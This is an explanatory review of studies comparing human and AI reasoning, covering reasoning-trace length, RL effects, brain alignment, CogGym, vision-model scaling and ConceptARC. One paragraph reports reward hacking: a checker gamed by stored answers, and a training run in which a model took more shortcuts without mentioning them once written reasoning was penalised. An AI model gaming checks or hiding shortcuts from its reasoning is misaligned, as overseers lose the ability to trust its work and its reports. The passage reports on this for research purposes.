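*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* compared R1 and V3 in September 2026 on problems whose form gives little clue to their difficulty. Each of 120 people read the beginning and end of 40 of 160 short stories and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. After removing the effect of length, the correlation with human times was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for V3. The difference was not significant, but the test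 treated the two correlations as coming from separate samples, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

ARC puzzles give the clearest sign that reasoning training contributes something. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues released and found a match only in the reasoning models.

| Problems | Reasoning models | DeepSeek-V3 |
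|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning tasks | 0.64 (R1) | 0.56 |
| Story explanations, adjusted for length | 0.33 (R1) | 0.20 |
| ARC puzzles (rank correlation) | 0.16 to 0.30 (five models) | −0.05 |

V3 solved only 4.5% of its ARC puzzles, so it may have stopped or gone wrong too early for its output to reflect the puzzles' difficulty. Reasoning training may matter most on problems that a model could not otherwise seriously attempt. On easier problems, it seems to add little to a match that already exists.

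None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward, because R1 also differs from V3 in its training text. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a base model with rewards and another on written traces, then compare both with people.

The story study also found that models and people tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Since 47.8% is below the 50% expected from guessing, the official answers to some of those items may be debatable, and a shared "error" on them could be a reasonable reading of the story. The match in effort depended more on how the model ran. When GPT-OSS-20B answered each item 25 times with some randomness, its average trace length correlated with human times at 0.55, compared with 0.41 for a single run without randomness.

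### Giving up and carrying on

A person and a model can both spend longer on hard problems and still behave differently when they get stuck. Suppose a person spends 10 seconds on an easy puzzle and, on a hard one, either solves it in 60 seconds or gives up after 40. A model writes 500 tokens for the easy puzzle and, on the hard one, either solves it in 3,000 tokens or fails after 6,000. A correlation across puzzles would show that both put more effort into the hard one, but not that the person's failed attempts are shorter than the successful ones while the model's are longer.

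Wang looked for this difference by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models produced longer traces when they failed. The ratio of effort on successful attempts to effort on failed ones was estimated to be about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

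Some people evidently stopped early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, while the slowest quarter involved 79. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length.

Intuitive judgments showed a similar difference between people and models, but results on the relational problems were mixed. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. In a joint analysis of the problems they shared, however, the models' successful attempts were shorter. Each model made only five to eight errors on those problems, too few to settle whether its successful attempts tend to be longer or shorter.

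Griffiths's account of human limits suggests why people might stop sooner. A person gives something up by spending another minute on a puzzle, while a reward for correct answers alone does not penalize a model for writing another thousand tokens. But Wang found that V3, which produced no reasoning trace, also wrote more when it failed on the relational problems, so this habit need not come from reward training. The data also contain only one attempt per model on each problem, so they show that models that failed on a problem wrote more than models that solved it, but can't show whether the same model writes more on a problem when it fails.

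The content of the traces also differs. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a comparison of human reasoning with traces from models including R1. People more often named their strategy, checked their progress and changed how they represented the problem, while models tended to work forwards in long, repetitive chains. In one of the article's examples, a checkerboard problem, a person gave a short argument from the pattern of colours, while R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates and switching between hypotheses. These differences in written reasoning are only indirect evidence about strategy, because a trace may not record a model's actual computation.

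### What changes inside the text

Reward training could teach a model new methods or make it use its existing methods more often. To investigate this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a copy trained with GRPO on mathematics problems (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, October 2026). On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The trained copy wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

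Zhang and colleagues then had the two models write together. At each step, each model identified its most probable next token given the text so far. If the two tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual; otherwise, the trained model's choice was added to the text. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovers about nine-tenths of the gain.

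| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Alright" first and its own most probable token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain by itself. The trained model nearly always opens this way, and the word presumably steers the base model towards text in which someone works through a problem carefully. But most of the gain came from later choices. Simple rules that inserted words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it, so the trained model must have learned something about when to change direction.

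These results suggest that the reward mostly changed which of the base model's possible continuations the trained model follows. That would explain why reasoning models keep some habits from next-word prediction. For example, o1 decoded ciphers better when the answer was probable text. But the 4% figure can make the change sound smaller than it is, because the trained model read the whole text before each choice, and one different word can alter everything that follows. The experiment covered only mathematics, and its main results come from one small model, though two other pairs of models gave similar results on an easier test.

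The reward also reduced the variety of approaches the model tried. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 67.5% for the combined system. GRPO doesn't prescribe an approach, but it strengthens whichever ones succeed in training, so a model can stop trying rarer approaches that would have solved other problems.

### Similarity to brain activity

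Ismayilzada and colleagues compared language models with functional MRI recordings of brain activity in 170 people as they thought up creative uses for everyday objects. Raters had scored the creativity of each person's idea, so the researchers could compare the models separately with brain activity for more creative and less creative ideas.

One study used representational similarity analysis to compare several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with brain activity. A version trained to give novel, surprising and varied answers resembled the activity behind creative ideas, but not the activity behind less creative ones, which other versions did resemble. A version trained for reasoning was negatively aligned with the activity behind creative ideas, meaning that objects it represented as similar tended to evoke dissimilar brain activity.

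What a model trains on after pretraining can therefore change how similar it is to the brain, and the change can differ between kinds of thought. But the reasoning version was distilled from R1, so the result shows the effect of imitating reasoning text, not of the reward itself. The researchers also used each model's best-matching layer, which can inflate scores by chance. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that weak methods and overlooked confounds can produce such similarities.

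### Rewards that miss part of the task

A reward encourages shortcuts when the checker tests only part of what developers want. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker runs it on three of them. A program that only stores those three sorted lists passes as easily as one that sorts, so training reinforces whichever kind the model writes. Penalising shortcuts can also fail if the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This made the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing, and Google cites the episode as a reason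 not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

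## Comparisons of many models, and how the choice of test affects them

Most of the studies discussed so far trained a few networks for the experiment or looked closely at one model. Surveys compare many finished models with the same human data. They cover a much wider range of models, but the developers chose how to train them for their own reasons, so it is harder to tell why one model resembles people more than another.

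### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments test everyday reasoning, such as working out what someone knows, who is to blame for a bad outcome, or how objects will move. Many of the questions have no right answer, so the researchers scored the models on how closely their answers matched people's.

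Each experiment was first converted into a common format. A program uses this format to produce a web page for people and a prompt for models, so people and models get closely matched instructions, materials and response options. Each model answered every question ten times.

Fit is $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the average human response and the average model response. On a rating scale, each question contributes one pair of averages. In multiple choice, each option contributes a pair: the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's runs that did. Suppose people rate three drivers' blame at 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it at 40, 50 and 60. $R^2$ is 1, because the two sets of ratings lie on a straight line, even though the model sees much smaller differences between the drivers. (Ratings of 80, 50 and 20 would also score 1, since squaring removes the sign.)

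| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough individual human data | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

To estimate human reliability, Wu and colleagues split each experiment's participants into random halves and correlated the halves' averages. They corrected this correlation, $r$, for the smaller groups with the formula $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.93 becomes 0.96, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.93. They could do this only for experiments with enough individual responses. On those, the best video fit was 0.23, so the gap between video fit and human reliability is wider than the headline figure of 0.43 suggests.

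In another respect, the human figures set a very high standard, so the gap between models and people, though real, is smaller than the table suggests. The figures measure how well the average of one half of a study's participants predicts the average of the other half, and a single person would usually do worse. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages scored 0.84 against the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.62 on the same experiments, and on three of them it fitted the original data slightly better than the new participants did.

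Some of the largest disagreements between people and models suggest that they use different strategies. In one experiment, people saw three numbers produced by an unknown program, 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 18% said yes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues suggest that people hedge between a rule (odd numbers) and similarity (numbers in the teens and thirties), whereas the models settle on the first simple rule that fits. However, only 11 people answered that question, and the researchers picked it because the gap was so large.

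### Do developers' targets explain the slow rise?

Larger and newer models generally fitted people better, but their fit rose much more slowly than their scores on tests of science, mathematics and coding. On the text experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.52 and its much more capable successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. (On the experiments with enough individual data, the scores were 0.51 and 0.55.)

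Wu and colleagues suggest that current training suits problems with checkable answers, whereas no program can confirm how much blame a driver deserves. This is plausible, but two of the survey's results complicate it. Questions about physical events often do have right answers, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's fit was lowest there, at 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. The researchers think this is partly because complex, moving scenes are hard to perceive. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, scored 0.42 on text, while an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 0.48. Centaur's training on human responses from other experiments evidently did not carry over well to this one.

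Part of the gap may come from the scales. A mathematics score is the percentage of right answers, so a perfect model gets 100%, but $R^2$ cannot be expected to go much above the reliability of the human data. $R^2$ is also a squared quantity, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.59 is a rise in correlation from 0.70 to 0.77. Without a common unit, we cannot say that one curve is steeper than the other. Ceiling effects cannot explain why fit rises slowly, however, because the best models are still well below the human figures, while the mathematics and coding scores have little room left to rise.

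Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and their results count against the idea that models depart from human answers because they reason better than people do. People averaged 79% on these experiments and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not significant, and Gemini fitted people better where it was more accurate relative to them. Familiarity with the published studies did not seem to matter either. Gemini could name the source paper for 17% of the experiments it was asked about, but its fit was not significantly better for the studies it recognised.

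Testing the explanation based on developers' targets would require training copies of the same model on the same text, rewarding one copy for checkable answers and another for matching human ratings, and then comparing both on new experiments.

### More accurate vision models and the visual cortex

Researchers once had good reason to expect that vision models would match biology more closely as their performance improved. Networks that recognized objects more accurately had usually been better at predicting the responses of neurons, including those in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing.

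Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this relationship had reversed. They used recordings from two monkeys that each saw 14 photographs in many positions, which revealed the parts of each picture that drove the neurons. For each of 135 networks, they used weighted sums of unit activity to predict the neurons' responses to a photograph left out of the fitting. Among the networks that predicted best for their level of accuracy, those more accurate on ImageNet made worse predictions. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces.

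Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. These networks predicted the neurons better than any of the others. Changing the training objective could therefore undo the decline that came with higher accuracy.

In a follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) placed the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet in one set of recordings. In another set, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy predicted the responses of IT neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Below the turning point, more accurate networks and those trained on more data predicted neural responses better. Above it, none of size, architecture or variety of training data explained which networks predicted best.

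Later studies found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues had found a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying architecture, size and the number of photographs. They measured how well each network matched recordings from four visual areas, and also whether it confused the same objects as primates do. The fitted curves were

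$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where $S$ is the match (1 is perfect) and $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations.

| Operations in training | Match to behaviour | Match to brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A researcher who tested only behaviour would conclude that more training keeps making networks more like primates, while one who tested only brain activity would conclude that it has almost stopped doing so.

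*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The networks' match to the brain levelled off in all eight. On average, more accurate networks still matched slightly better, but the gains shrank at the highest accuracies.

The plateau is better supported because it comes from networks trained under controlled conditions and from many more pictures. A decline could still be real for particular neurons. Linsley and colleagues' 2023 recordings came from regions selected for their response to faces, and an average over many brain areas could hide a decline in one of them. Both groups agree that, past a certain accuracy, further improvement at naming objects does little to make a network more brain-like.

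The method of measurement can affect a model's score more than the choice of network does. In the 2026 study, the largest gains in score came from using more brain data to fit the link between a network's activity and the brain's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models got effectively equal scores, and that the best ones predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. Such similar scores cannot show which of the models works like a brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) adds that an overall score can hide mismatches, because it does not show which aspects of the brain's response a model has recovered. Behavioural scores can also depend on small details of the test. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), two widely used test platforms give different results for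 error consistency because one standardises the apparent size of the images.

### Eighty-six networks and a category-learning task

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared 86 pretrained networks with people on two learning tasks. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. Unknown to them, the answer depended on a single property, such as how metallic the object was. Every photograph was new, so they had to generalise from feedback on earlier ones. In the other task, 82 people chose between two pictures whose rewards depended on the same kind of property.

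The networks did not learn the tasks themselves. For each trial, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a network's activity for the earlier photographs, used it to predict the next answer, and checked how well these predictions accounted for people's choices. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss of the model}}{\text{loss of random guessing}}$$

A model whose loss is two-thirds of that from guessing scores 0.33.

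Versions of the caption-trained network CLIP took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task. Among the vision models, those trained on more images tended to match people more closely (a rank correlation of 0.52), as did larger models (0.48).

The ranking depended heavily on the test. Networks that did well on these tasks also tended to be better at predicting which of three objects people pick as the odd one out (correlation 0.54), as expected, since the researchers had built the tasks from such judgments. But they tended to be worse at relying on the same parts of a picture as people (correlation −0.48). Similarly, larger language models fit CogGym better but fit reading times less well. Demircan and colleagues also tried three methods designed to make networks more human-like, including the harmonizer, but none consistently improved the fit to people's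 choices.

### Why surveys cannot isolate the objective

CLIP differs from most of the other networks in its objective, its use of captions as well as pictures, and the size of its training set, which ranges from 400 million to 2 billion images. Suppose a survey compares ten caption-trained networks with huge training sets to ten picture-only networks with small ones. If the caption-trained networks fit people better, the captions and the amount of training data explain the result equally well. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the two explanations, because the survey contains no picture-only network with a huge training set.

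Demircan and colleagues partly solved this problem with networks that another team had trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. Some learned to match pictures with captions, some learned to match altered copies of the same picture, and some did both. At each network size, the networks trained on captions fitted people better than those trained only on altered copies, and the ones that did both fitted best. So the number of pictures cannot explain all of CLIP's advantage. The data could still explain it, because captions are written by people and contain information that altered copies of a picture do not. The caption-matching objective cannot be separated from its data, because a network needs captions to learn to match them.

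The researchers note that the ideal study would train every combination of architecture, size, objective and dataset, which would take far too much computation. Smaller studies are possible, such as training networks on coarse labels, which changed only the labels. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes a design that trains the same large network three times, once each on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million images of cells and 10 million satellite images. In Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled set, training on handwritten digits barely improved the match to the brain, so more training helps only if the images have suitable content.

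Surveys also treat related models as independent. Many of the 86 networks share a dataset or a design, as do many of the 50 language models in CogGym, so a trend across them rests on fewer independent cases than there are models. Among the CogGym models with published weights, fit rose with size in every format. After allowing for size, newer models did not fit significantly better on text or images. Recent changes in training may therefore have added little, although developers usually train larger models on more text, so the apparent effect of size may be due to the amount of data.

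### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, show how much an assessment of a model can change when researchers score more than its final answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style grid puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Three reasoning models had to produce the output grid and state the rule that turns the input grid into it. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect.

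In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote almost exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grid as a table of numbers, with each colour coded as a digit from 0 to 9. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but it relied on the arbitrary colour numbers and gave the wrong grid on the test item.

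| | Correct grids, puzzles as numbers | Correct grids, puzzles as images | Intended rule, puzzles as images | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | About 19% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not comparable | About 7% |

In the last column, the models received the puzzles as numbers and people received them as images. There, o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people, but it more often reached them by a rule the designers had not intended, so accuracy alone overstates its grasp of the intended rules. When the models received images, accuracy instead understated their grasp, because all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. This was partly because they misjudged the grid's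 size.

The human data in this comparison are incomplete, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were too unclear to classify and the team had no human rules for incorrect grids. People might use number-based shortcuts too if they saw numbers. A model's stated rule may not be the procedure it used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying showed. In over 90% of the cases the team checked, the grid did follow from the stated rule, which makes it more likely that the models used those rules but does not prove it. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

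Another way to learn more than a single answer shows is to test a model several times on each puzzle. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the models they tried, all with published weights, got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63% accuracy made errors at random, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. A result close to 24% would therefore mean that the model solves some puzzles reliably and fails others repeatedly. The models' internal representations grouped puzzles more by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concept the designers had in mind.

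### Performance, competence and unfair comparisons

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A fluent speaker may stumble over a sentence when tired, and a student may pass an exam by memorising past papers. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines need the same distinction, and that a fair test gives both similar constraints. For example, when he and Zhenglong Zhou showed people altered images that fool networks and asked them to guess which label a machine had given each one, they often guessed correctly, even though people seem immune to such images.

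Critics of benchmarks often worry that machines look better than they are, as o3 did when Beger and colleagues scored only its grids. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite mistake. He argues that critics often hold machines to an idealised picture of human thought that people don't live up to. They may fault a network for relying on superficial cues without checking how often people do the same. CogGym avoids the crudest form of this mistake by using real human responses, but it averages them over many people, and the average is more consistent than any one person could be.

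Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further ways to underrate a model. The first is to overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In a study of complex nested sentences, people received instructions and practice but the language models did not. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a few examples first, they did better than the people had. The models' difficulty with image puzzles looks similar, since they often found the rule but could not produce the grid. The second way is to dismiss a strategy as not real competence simply because it differs from the human one.

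That second warning applies to the unintended rules in ConceptARC, which Beger and colleagues are careful not to call wrong. Whether such a rule shows a lack of competence depends on what the test is for. An unintended rule is evidence that a model doesn't solve puzzles as people do, but to judge whether the model can reason abstractly, we need to know whether the rule still works on new puzzles. Sorting shapes by colour number fails when the numbers change, whereas Haiku's unusual way of adding gives correct sums.

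### When a test becomes part of the task

The choice of test can also affect which model a developer chooses, which makes the test part of the task specification. Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of the cow classifier from different random seeds. All of them score 100% on the ordinary test, but only four recognize cows by the animal rather than the grass. A developer who picks a copy by its score on the ordinary test has a 1 in 5 chance of getting one of those four. If the test also includes cows on beaches, the developer will pick one of the four every time, even though the training is the same.

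Selection of this kind is weaker than a training objective, because it cannot produce a strategy that none of the copies learned. But developers repeat it, keeping the designs and training methods that score well and building the next models from them. The vision results may be an example, since researchers spent a decade keeping whatever raised accuracy on ImageNet, and nothing in that process favoured the features that primates use. The surveys cannot confirm this, because datasets and models also grew over the same period.

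Grid puzzles have faced similar pressure. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and Beger and colleagues note that leading AI companies now routinely report ARC scores for new models. If only correct grids count, a rule about colour numbers scores as well as a rule about objects that produces the same grid. The team's preliminary experiments suggest that models have overfitted to the standard number code for colours in ARC and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. Training on similar puzzles could cause this as easily as selection by score.

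If developers began choosing models by their scores on CogGym, a test of human likeness, they would favour models that reproduce average human ratings, however those models do so. Brain-Score, an online ranking of vision models by their match to brain recordings and behaviour, keeps some of its data private. That stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still submit many versions of a model and keep the one that ranks highest.
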